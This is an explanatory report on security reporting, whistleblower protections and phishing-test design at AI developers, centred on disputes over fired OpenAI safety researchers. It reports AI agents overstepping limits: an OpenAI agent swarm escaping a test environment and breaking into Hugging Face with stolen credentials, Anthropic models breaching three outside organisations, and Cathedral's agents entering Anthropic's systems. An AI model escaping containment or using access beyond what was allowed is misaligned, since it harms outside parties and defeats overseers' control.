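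In July, a month before the reassignment, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It was OpenAI's worst known security failure. Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives told them the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

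These accounts rely on anonymous sources and people who were unhappy with the company, though The New York Times saw the emails. They suggest that staff at OpenAI felt able to warn their bosses, since some went as far as the board. Staff complained that the warnings achieved little. It's unclear whether the warnings or the Hugging Face break-in led to the reassignment in August, but an employee could easily conclude that it took an incident to get managers to act.

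### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI and that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident.

OpenAI said that an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers it fired "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that they allegedly shared it with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI later told NPR (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026) that each had broken its policies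 more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, which implies that part of the problem did involve that work.

A week later, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and described their dismissals on social media.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
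|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he had communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | He shared no company intellectual property, removed sensitive details and checked with his managers |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and opened the email by accident |

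Korbak said that OpenAI gave him the reason only verbally and without details. All three denied leaking a story about OpenAI's models to The Information, a technology news site.

Wang's case is most relevant to the engineer who types her password into a fake page at 6 pm. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the executive's messages appeared in Wang's inbox with nothing to distinguish them from her own. When she clicked on a sensitive one, she told the executive "within minutes" and asked IT again to remove her access. If that is accurate and complete, she did what a security team would want, and OpenAI then gave the access as its reason for dismissing her. But OpenAI says there was a pattern of violations, and it may have evidence that would change this assessment. Nobody outside the company knows whether it learned about the email from Wang's report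 or from its logs, or whether it would have dismissed her for the email alone.

Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not disclosed what information was involved or who received it. METR declined to comment on the firings. OpenAI may have good reasons for its silence, such as the privacy of its former staff or the prospect of a lawsuit. The researchers also have an obvious interest in having their own version believed.

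Balesni and OpenAI also disagree about whether the company was punishing the three researchers for speaking out. Balesni called the official reason a pretext. All three had warned publicly about AI risk in September, but Tech Times UK found no reporting that linked those comments to the dismissals. On 11 September, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader agreed "strongly" with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The strongest point in the company's favour is that, by the researchers' count, 394 of its employees signed a petition for slower AI development, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have dismissed them for it.

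But staff may be afraid even if OpenAI is telling the truth. The researchers write that if behaviour that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". A just culture policy works only if people can tell an honest error from a sackable one beforehand. The three researchers' colleagues have heard a vague accusation and a detailed denial, and will probably remember the denial. The researchers asked OpenAI for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help whoever is right about the dismissals.

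In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary for Fortune, Koch (2026) presents the dismissals as evidence that self-regulation is dangerous. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he starts from a firm view. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) makes the narrower point that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats then asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers.

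### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dispute

OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner worked on the team looking for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that he was an ally of chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman the previous November. Silicon UK reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation, but that it wasn't clear what the two had allegedly leaked.

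That June, Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing model weights or research secrets. He said he shared it with some board members after a security incident, and that the human resources department gave him a formal warning for doing so. According to him, OpenAI told him when it dismissed him that the memo was a major reason. He said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments, after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, which he thought was already public.

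An OpenAI spokeswoman said in July 2024 that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised, that they "did not lead to his separation", and that it disagreed with his description of its security. She added that OpenAI had dealt with the incident and told its board about it before he joined.

Outsiders can't settle this either. Aschenbrenner published a long essay calling for much tighter security at AI companies in the same month as the interview, so his story suited his argument. OpenAI had an equally good reason to deny that it had punished a warning. In both 2024 and 2026, however, the dispute was partly about documents that a researcher had shared with outside experts after removing what he considered sensitive. OpenAI and its staff apparently still hadn't agreed by 2026 on what staff could share.

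### Reporting channels inside the companies

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After journalists revealed this, Altman apologised and the company released former employees from the agreements. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws weren't enough, because those laws focus on illegal activity and many AI risks weren't yet regulated.

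OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy* that October. Staff can go to a manager, to the legal or personnel department, or to an anonymous hotline, and the company says it won't retaliate against anyone who reports in good faith or who contacts a regulator.

In the October 2024 version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report possible breaches of the policy to the executive in charge of it. Reports about that executive can go to the board. Since the policy includes security standards for model weights, an engineer who finds weights in an exposed folder could report it through this channel. Anthropic also said it wouldn't use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

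Google's code of conduct, which covers Google DeepMind's staff, tells employees to report suspected violations to a manager, the personnel department or an ethics helpline, and bans retaliation. It is a general code for a very large company, so employees must decide for themselves whether, say, sharing model weights carelessly counts as a violation.

All three channels suit someone who wants to report a colleague or a weakness, but they offer little reassurance to someone who has made a mistake. A ban on retaliation protects an employee from punishment for speaking, but not necessarily for what she admits to. None of the three companies promises in these documents that an employee who reports that she clicked a phishing link will escape discipline. They may well make that promise in internal security rules, but outsiders can't check.

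### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass reports to directors every quarter.

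The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of "critical safety incidents". The theft of model weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. An engineer who moves weights between servers may therefore not be protected, though she is one of the people most likely to notice a security weakness.

For staff the law does cover, the second ground is more useful than it looks. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer must publish a plan for managing its risks and then follow it, although the state sets no minimum standard for the plan. The plan has to cover how the company secures unreleased weights. So if a company's plan says two people must approve every copy of the weights, and a safety researcher finds that one person's approval is enough, she can report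 a violation of the law. If the plan never mentioned approvals, she probably can't. Staff therefore have more protection when their company's plan is detailed.

Other employees in California can rely on an older law, which protects anyone who tells a superior or a government agency about something they reasonably believe is illegal.

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive covers far more people, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. It protects reports of breaches of EU law in the fields it lists, such as product safety, data protection and network security. Employers with at least 50 workers must run a reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. An employer that dismisses someone who has reported a breach must prove that it had another reason.

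Since August 2026, the directive has also covered breaches of the EU's AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models. A warning about badly protected model weights could therefore qualify for protection, even if no catastrophe seems likely. But an engineer in San Francisco would struggle to enforce European protections against an American employer. DeepMind's many London staff depend on British law, which protects disclosures about crimes, breaches of legal duties and dangers to health and safety.

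| | Admitting one's own mistake | Reporting a colleague's suspicious conduct | Reporting a weak defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company channels | Covers speaking up, not the mistake | Yes | Yes, if it breaks the law or company policy |
| California's SB 53 (safety staff only) | Almost never | Only if it breaks the act or risks a catastrophe | If it breaks the company's published plan or risks a catastrophe |
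| EU directive | Covers speaking up, not the mistake | If it breaks EU law in a listed field | Probably, if it leaves a powerful model or personal data unprotected |

Legislators wrote these laws for people who expose wrongdoing by their employer, so the gap in the left-hand column is not surprising. An engineer who has clicked on a malicious link isn't exposing anybody, so her employer's own promise is probably the only protection she has. Warnings about security could get better protection under Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, which would cover American staff who report a security lapse that might let somebody steal AI technology.

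Under SB 53, companies also have to report critical safety incidents to regulators within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger. They can meet those deadlines only if staff tell them quickly. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers also give regulators confidential records of security violations and statistics on insider risk. That would be valuable, as long as regulators don't treat a high count as a bad sign.

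### Pressures that could keep staff quiet

No published study has measured whether staff at AI companies hold back security reports, or why. The rest of this section is inference from the cases at OpenAI and from research in other industries.

Leak hunts are the pressure most likely to silence people who have made a mistake. Investigators looking for a leaker start with who opened a document and who talked to outsiders, and an employee who reports an accident volunteers that information about herself. Wang's account, whether or not it is complete, gives her former colleagues a vivid example. Leak hunts may have less effect on reports that more than one person can make. Suppose ten engineers notice an exposed folder and each independently has a 30% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 97%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 10%, the company still has a 65% chance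 of finding out. But only one person knows that she read a login code to a stranger, so if fear cuts her chance of reporting by the same amount, the company loses two-thirds of such reports.

A developer can't simply stop looking for leakers, but the harm to reporting probably depends on how it investigates. Staff can accept a strict rule that they understand, and an investigator who considers what someone did separately from the fact that they reported it.

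Competition for speed is more likely to discourage warnings about weak defences. Fixing a weakness often delays a project, and Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". An employee who raises a problem and is told that the release date comes first has little reason to raise the next one. Positive feedback seemed to encourage reporting at the Swiss logistics company, so dismissing a report might discourage it. The staff who kept warning OpenAI for years are a reason to doubt this, though they may be unusually persistent. Pressure for speed is probably less likely to stop someone from reporting that she clicked on a link, because the report takes a minute. It could still deter her if she knows that the security team will take her laptop the night before a deadline.

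Preparing to sell shares could encourage or discourage reporting. Anthropic listed in November 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rebuilding its leadership ahead of an expected listing. A written warning about weak security is awkward for a company preparing to list, because investors may later ask why it did not disclose what it knew. Managers may therefore prefer to hear bad news in conversation, which leaves no record and makes it easier to forget. Employees who own shares may hesitate as well. Someone with $2 million of stock who thinks her warning could lower the price by 1% stands to lose $20,000. The theft of the company's model weights would presumably cost her much more, but she may think that unlikely.

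But a listed company has to be more open. American rules require it to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, meaning that it would matter to investors. Federal law also protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. If a company told investors that it restricts access to its model weights, an engineer who reported that it didn't might have a claim to protection that she lacked before the listing.

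## How should an AI developer run these tests?

An AI developer should first make stolen passwords useless, then run announced drills in which all staff practise reporting, and limit surprise tests to people who have agreed to them. No company appears to have tried this whole programme and published the results, and there is little evidence for some of its rules.

| Rule | Main reason | Strength of support |
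|---|---|---|
| Give staff login keys that fake sites can't use before testing anyone | A fooled employee has no password worth stealing | Strong, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the trick |
| Tell all staff that tests happen | Secret tests feel like surveillance | Weak; mostly expert advice |
| Make agreement to tougher tests a condition of access to model weights | People mind tests less if they consented | Moderate for attitudes, none for behaviour |
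| Use no lures about pay, leave, health or layoffs | These lures caused most of the scandals | Moderate; the one experiment on pay found a small effect |
| Don't penalise an honest failure that the person reports | Fear is a reason to hide mistakes | Moderate in aviation, untested in security |
| Keep names from line managers and insider investigators | Staff won't confess to people who can harm them | Weak; an inference from aviation |
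| Answer every report | People who hear back seem to report more | Moderate; one company's data, with an imperfect comparison |

### Protect logins first

Testing whether people type passwords into fake pages matters much less if a password alone can't let an attacker in. A physical security key holds a separate secret for each website, and a passkey does the same in software. When someone logs in, the site sends a random number, the browser gives the key the site's address, and the key signs the number with the secret for that address. If the engineer at 6 pm lands on a fake page, the key has no secret for that page's address and signs nothing, however convincing the page looks.

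Google's *On Fire Drills and Phishing Tests* (2024), a post on the company's security blog, says Google "hasn't had to seriously worry about password phishing in nearly a decade" because it uses such keys and requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions. The post gives no figures, but the claim is believable given how the keys work.

*Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* warns that attackers can trick help-desk staff into resetting passwords, or take over the phone numbers that receive login codes. A company that uses security keys still needs somebody to replace lost ones, so its first surprise test should probably be a call to the help desk from a tester posing as an engineer who has lost hers. If the caller gets a new key without proving who she is, the company should change the procedure, not coach the person who answered. Other tests could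 cover attacks that keys don't prevent, such as a request to run a command on a laptop or approve a copy of the weights.

IBM's *Social Engineering Training* defends live tests, which IBM sells, partly because they check email filters and intrusion alarms as well as people. A test checks these defences only if the tester has to get past them. Google complains that the American government's rules for cloud services require providers to let testers through these defences, which makes staff look more vulnerable than they are. Letting a test through the filters also creates a gap that real attackers could use if someone forgets to close it afterwards. If a developer does this, one named person should close the gap the same day.

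### Announced drills for everyone

Those government rules require Google to run phishing tests every year, but it would like to replace the tests. Its post compares them with surprise fire evacuations about a century ago, which were more likely to injure people than to make them safer. Survival improved when builders added wider doors, lighted exit signs and, later, sprinklers, and when evacuation exercises became announced training.

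Google's proposed "phishing fire drill" is an email that says it is a phishing drill. It explains what a real phishing email might ask for, such as a password or a suspicious command, and asks the recipient to report it in the company's usual way. The company records how many people finish the exercise, how soon the first report arrives after someone opens the email, and how many reports come in within 1, 4, 8 and 24 hours.

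An announced drill tricks nobody and gives everyone practice, not only the people who click. New employees learn where the report button is, and the security team learns whether it works on a phone. But no published trial seems to have compared announced drills with surprise tests. Google objects that surprise tests swamp the people who respond to attacks with thousands of needless reports, though the drill it proposes would also produce up to 3,000 reports at a company with 3,000 employees. The security team would at least know when to expect them and could sort them automatically.

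An announced drill can't measure whether staff would recognise a convincing fake, because they know the email is a drill. It can't measure the self-report rate either, since nobody has made a mistake to admit. Reporting times will also look too good, because in a real attack people may lose time wondering whether the email is genuine and whether it is worth bothering anyone. Even if 95% of staff complete every drill, an engineer who is fooled by a real attack might still not report it.

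A developer could change the drill so that staff practise the harder kind of report, in which they admit their own mistake. Staff would click on a harmless link, then send the security team a message saying, "I clicked on something and I think I gave away my password." Practising this when nothing is at stake might make it easier to do after a real mistake. Nobody has tested this, but at a minute each, 3,000 employees would need only 50 hours in total.

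### Who gets a surprise test, and about what

Researchers who study discrimination in hiring face a similar problem, because employers who know about a test will behave better. *Do black lives matter to employers?*, one such study, accepts deception if no honest method would overcome that problem, the topic matters to society, and the harm to participants and others is minimal. A developer could judge its own tests by the same conditions. A fake invoice sent to all 3,000 employees is hard to justify, since an announced drill teaches reporting just as well, but it is much easier to justify a deceptive call to the help desk that controls logins for staff with access to model weights.

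The company should tell all staff what kinds of test it runs, which subjects it never uses, who sees the names and what happens to people who fail. Only the dates and lures need to stay secret. CREST warns that people who don't know about simulations feel watched and come to see the security team as the enemy. The announcement may make staff a little more alert, but that hardly distorts the results, since real attackers will face the same alert staff.

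People with access to model weights need harder tests, such as phone calls and approaches from fake colleagues, because skilled attackers will single them out. They should agree to these tests before they get access. *Honesty in Human Subject Research* argues that explaining a deception afterwards doesn't put it right, because people can't consent to it retrospectively. Schwab and colleagues also found that consent made tests more acceptable to the people they surveyed.

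Agreement to testing isn't entirely voluntary if an engineer needs access to the weights to do her job. If someone refuses, the company can offer them a role at the same pay that doesn't involve direct access. The agreement should also set limits, for example that testers will never call employees' personal phones or contact their families. It shouldn't cover loyalty tests, which need a separate justification and carry much greater risks for innocent people.

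An AI company should extend the ban on lures about pay, leave, health and layoffs to cover visas and share sales. Social-Engineer, a firm that sells these tests, suggests replacing a fake holiday bonus with a raffle for a $15 gift card. That is kinder, but an AI developer doesn't need to offer staff a false gift.

The company can teach staff openly about scams that promise money or jobs, perhaps with materials like NPSA's *How to Run a Social Engineering Campaign*, which explains what an approach might look like. Somebody outside the security team should read each lure on the day it goes out, because a harmless message can become cruel if staff have just heard about a restructure.

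### After someone fails

The promise to staff should be short enough to remember. A company might write: "If you report a mistake as soon as you realise you made it, we won't discipline you or mention it in your review. This applies to tests and real attacks. It doesn't cover theft or taking risks you knew were serious."

The best evidence for this promise is that reports rose after Denmark protected its air traffic controllers, and the best evidence against it is that clicks fell at the South Korean IT company that announced penalties. But a developer can lose its model weights if an engineer keeps quiet about a real attack, so it has more to lose from silence than from a few extra clicks.

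An employee who fails a test and doesn't report it shouldn't face discipline, since logs can't show whether she noticed her mistake. A conversation is enough. If she keeps failing, the company may have to restrict her access for a while, but it should explain why and not cut her pay.

The company should also limit how much reporting disrupts people's work. A spare laptop that is ready to use within an hour would help an engineer who fears that reporting will leave her without one the night before a deadline.

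Only two or three people should be able to see the names of staff who failed. Managers can see totals for large groups, but not for small ones. At a 10% click rate, a team of ten would have one person who clicked on average, and the manager could probably guess who. Social-Engineer's *The Ethical Architect* (2026) similarly advises managers who get an employee to open up about a mistake to keep it between the two of them until there is a solution, because people who feel tricked even once will stop telling them the truth. This is a practitioner's opinion, but it fits Naviair's arrangement for air traffic controllers, whose managers don't normally learn who reported an error.

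Insider investigators lose little by not seeing phishing test results, since failing a test is almost no evidence of disloyalty. They do need to know when a real attacker has approached an engineer, but the security team can tell them that without sharing her test results. The exception is when a test happens to uncover evidence of deliberate theft, and staff should know about this exception before they agree to be tested.

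The security team should answer every report, telling the employee whether the message was a test, an attack or harmless, and what the team did about it. Software can send most of the answers. If someone admits typing her password into a fake page, the team should thank her before giving her instructions. Reports of weak defences take longer to answer, but the team should still give a decision and a reason, given the complaints at OpenAI that warnings led to little.

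### Rules of engagement

Before any test, the testers and the company should agree in writing on what the testers may do and when they must stop. Security firms call this document the rules of engagement. InGuardians' *Ethics and Social Engineering Exercises* (2022) starts with the goal of the exercise, the targets and the tactics. The limits can be very specific. Praetorian's *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing* allows its testers one password guess per account per hour in one type of attack. A similar limit for phone tests might be one call per person each quarter, only in working hours, with no second attempt after a refusal.

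An executive outside the security team should authorise each test, after the legal and personnel departments have seen the plan. Testers who enter a building usually carry a letter of authorisation, but a real intruder can forge one. A guard who catches someone should therefore check the letter by ringing the number in the company directory, not the one on the letter.

At least two people at the company should know about every test, and one of them should always be reachable. Either of them can stop the test without giving a reason. The tester has to stop and explain if the target becomes distressed or is about to do real damage. For example, if an engineer on a call agrees to send a "colleague" a genuine file about how the company stores its weights, the tester has learned enough and should end the call before she sends it.

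A developer that lets AI agents phone or message its own staff should restrict them technically, for example to a fixed list of employees, because written instructions aren't always enough. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its AI models had broken into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, the company had given the models a fictional scenario and asked them to retrieve a hidden piece of information from another machine. bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) attributes the break-ins to a configuration error that gave the models access to the open internet. Two of the organisations told Anthropic they hadn't noticed.

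A test also makes it easier to miss a real attack. Suppose the security team sends a fake document-sharing email one morning, and a criminal sends a similar one that afternoon. An analyst who knows about the test might dismiss reports of both. To prevent this, the testers can put a unique code in each fake message and log everything they do. Analysts treat every report as real until someone who knows about the test confirms the code. If the code doesn't match, that person stops all tests. The testers then hand over their logs so that responders can tell the test from the attack, and staff hear that an attack is under way.

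### Cathedral and Anthropic

Cathedral and Anthropic disagreed about the rules after Cathedral entered Anthropic's business systems in October 2026. The entry didn't require deceiving an employee, so it wasn't an adversarial test of staff, but such a test would raise the same problems of permission and disclosure.

Cathedral, a start-up founded in 2026 by four former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Its researchers tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software but failed. Their AI agents then got in through software from Anthropic's suppliers.

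*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026) adds that Anthropic informed federal officials and disabled the affected software until the vendors confirmed they had fixed it.

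Yildirim (2026) reports in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* that Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done, and of exaggerating the implications for national security. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, in line with good research practice.

Anthropic's published rules, as of May 2026, partly explain the dispute. Researchers may exploit a weakness only as far as needed to prove that it exists. They must not intentionally read communications on Anthropic's systems, and must report any data they see by accident. They may not keep data, and they need Anthropic's written agreement before telling anyone else about a weakness.

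Cathedral may have followed the rules if the agents only proved that they could open the salary records, meeting notes and Slack messages, but it probably didn't if they read many of them. Neither company has published the logs, which would show what the agents did. The Washington Post also reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report, and it isn't publicly known whether Anthropic had agreed to that.

Both companies have reasons to describe the events in their own favor. Cathedral sells cybersecurity to the government, and one of its founders was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. Anthropic was about to list its shares. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer at the AI coding company Cognition, read the report at the newspaper's request. He thought that Cathedral had found a serious problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. His judgement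 supports Cathedral's finding but doesn't settle whether the company followed the rules.

A developer could avoid much of this argument by having outside testers work through a connection that records everything they do, with each side keeping a copy of the record. The testers would also have to call a named contact as soon as they got in, and wait for permission before opening anything. Under Anthropic's rules, the company alone decides whether a researcher has acted in good faith. This is normal for an open programme, but it means the company decides disputes in which it is a party. For a test that could expose employees' private data, the contract should name an outside person to judge whether the testers acted in good faith.

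Anthropic requires researchers to attach their username to the requests they send, which helps the company tell research from crime. A criminal could copy a username, though, so its presence doesn't justify ignoring an alarm. Anthropic was right to cut off Cathedral's access when it did, whoever was behind the activity.

The rules also forbid phishing or phoning Anthropic's staff. That is sensible, since a stranger looking for a reward has little reason to care how employees feel afterwards. A developer therefore can't rely on its bug bounty programme to test whether its help desk would reset a login for an impostor, and has to commission that test itself.

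The people whose salaries and messages Cathedral's agents could reach presumably never agreed to the test. After any test like this, a company should tell its staff what the testers could see and whether they kept any of it. Otherwise, staff may find out from the news, as Tribune's journalists learned of their company's apology.

### Testing the no-penalty promise

A developer can find out whether the no-penalty promise works by giving it to half of its staff first. Suppose it has 400 people with access to model weights and tests each of them four times a year. It gives the promise to 200 of them, chosen at random, and keeps the other 200 under the existing rules until the trial ends. At a 10% click rate, the 1,600 tests produce about 160 clicks a year, or 80 in each group.

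The company then compares the self-report rates. Suppose that 40% of those who click under the old rules report it, and the company wants to be able to detect a rise to 60%. The standard formula for the number of clicks needed in each group is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.2² ≈ 94

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The 0.2 is the difference between the two rates. With 80 clicks per group, the chance of detecting the rise is about 73%, so the company needs a fifth test, in the second year.

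The formula assumes that every click is independent evidence. In practice, the same people click repeatedly, and someone who reported a click last time will probably do so again. If each person who clicks does so 1.5 times on average, and her decisions to report have a correlation of 0.5, the company needs about 25% more clicks, or 118 per group, which takes six tests. The click rate matters even more.

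| Click rate | Clicks per group in each test | Tests needed for 94 clicks per group |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 8 | 12 |
| 10% | 20 | 5 |
| 20% | 40 | 3 |

Sending harder lures to finish sooner could make the trial miss the effect of the promise if too few people notice that they have been fooled.

Detecting a smaller improvement, from 40% to 50%, would take about 384 clicks per group, or nearly five years of tests. The promise may therefore still be working even if the company sees no clear difference after 15 months. A developer that improved its security by cutting its list from 400 people to 100 would also need a longer trial, with 19 tests instead of 5 to reach 94 clicks per group.

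Several developers could get an answer faster by pooling their results. Three companies of this size would collect about 60 clicks per group in each round, so they would have enough after two rounds. Each company would split its staff at random into two groups and compare them before the differences were combined, so the companies could use different lures. Each would need to share only the number of clicks and self-reports in each group. An outside organisation could combine the results without publishing any company's figures.

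The promise could make people careless, so the company should also compare the share of all recipients who click and don't report it. In this example, that share is 6% under the old rules and 4% under the promise. Detecting that difference takes about 1,860 messages per group, or ten quarterly tests, so for a single company this comparison is more useful as a warning sign than as a main result.

Colleagues will talk, so an engineer without the promise who sits next to one who has it may assume that it covers her too. That would make the promise look less effective than it is. Assigning whole teams to one group or the other reduces this problem, but teammates tend to behave alike, so the trial would need more clicks.

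To measure the self-report rate, the company also has to wait before revealing the test. Baillon and colleagues explained their trial to everyone at the Dutch ministry the day after the last fake email, including its purpose, how they had protected people's privacy, and that there were no consequences for giving away details. A developer could do the same the morning after its test. The security team should immediately tell anyone who reports before then that it was a test, so that they don't spend the night worrying, and can ask them not to tell colleagues until the morning.

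Before the first test, the company should write down which comparison will decide the question. Otherwise it could pick whichever result looks best. *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention*, a phishing trial at a hospital, chose clicking as its main outcome in advance and measured it among 819 people. Its surveys covered only 62 people, so the researchers treated those results as ideas for later work. A developer could make the self-report rate its main result and treat other comparisons, such as whether researchers report more often than engineers, as ideas for later tests.
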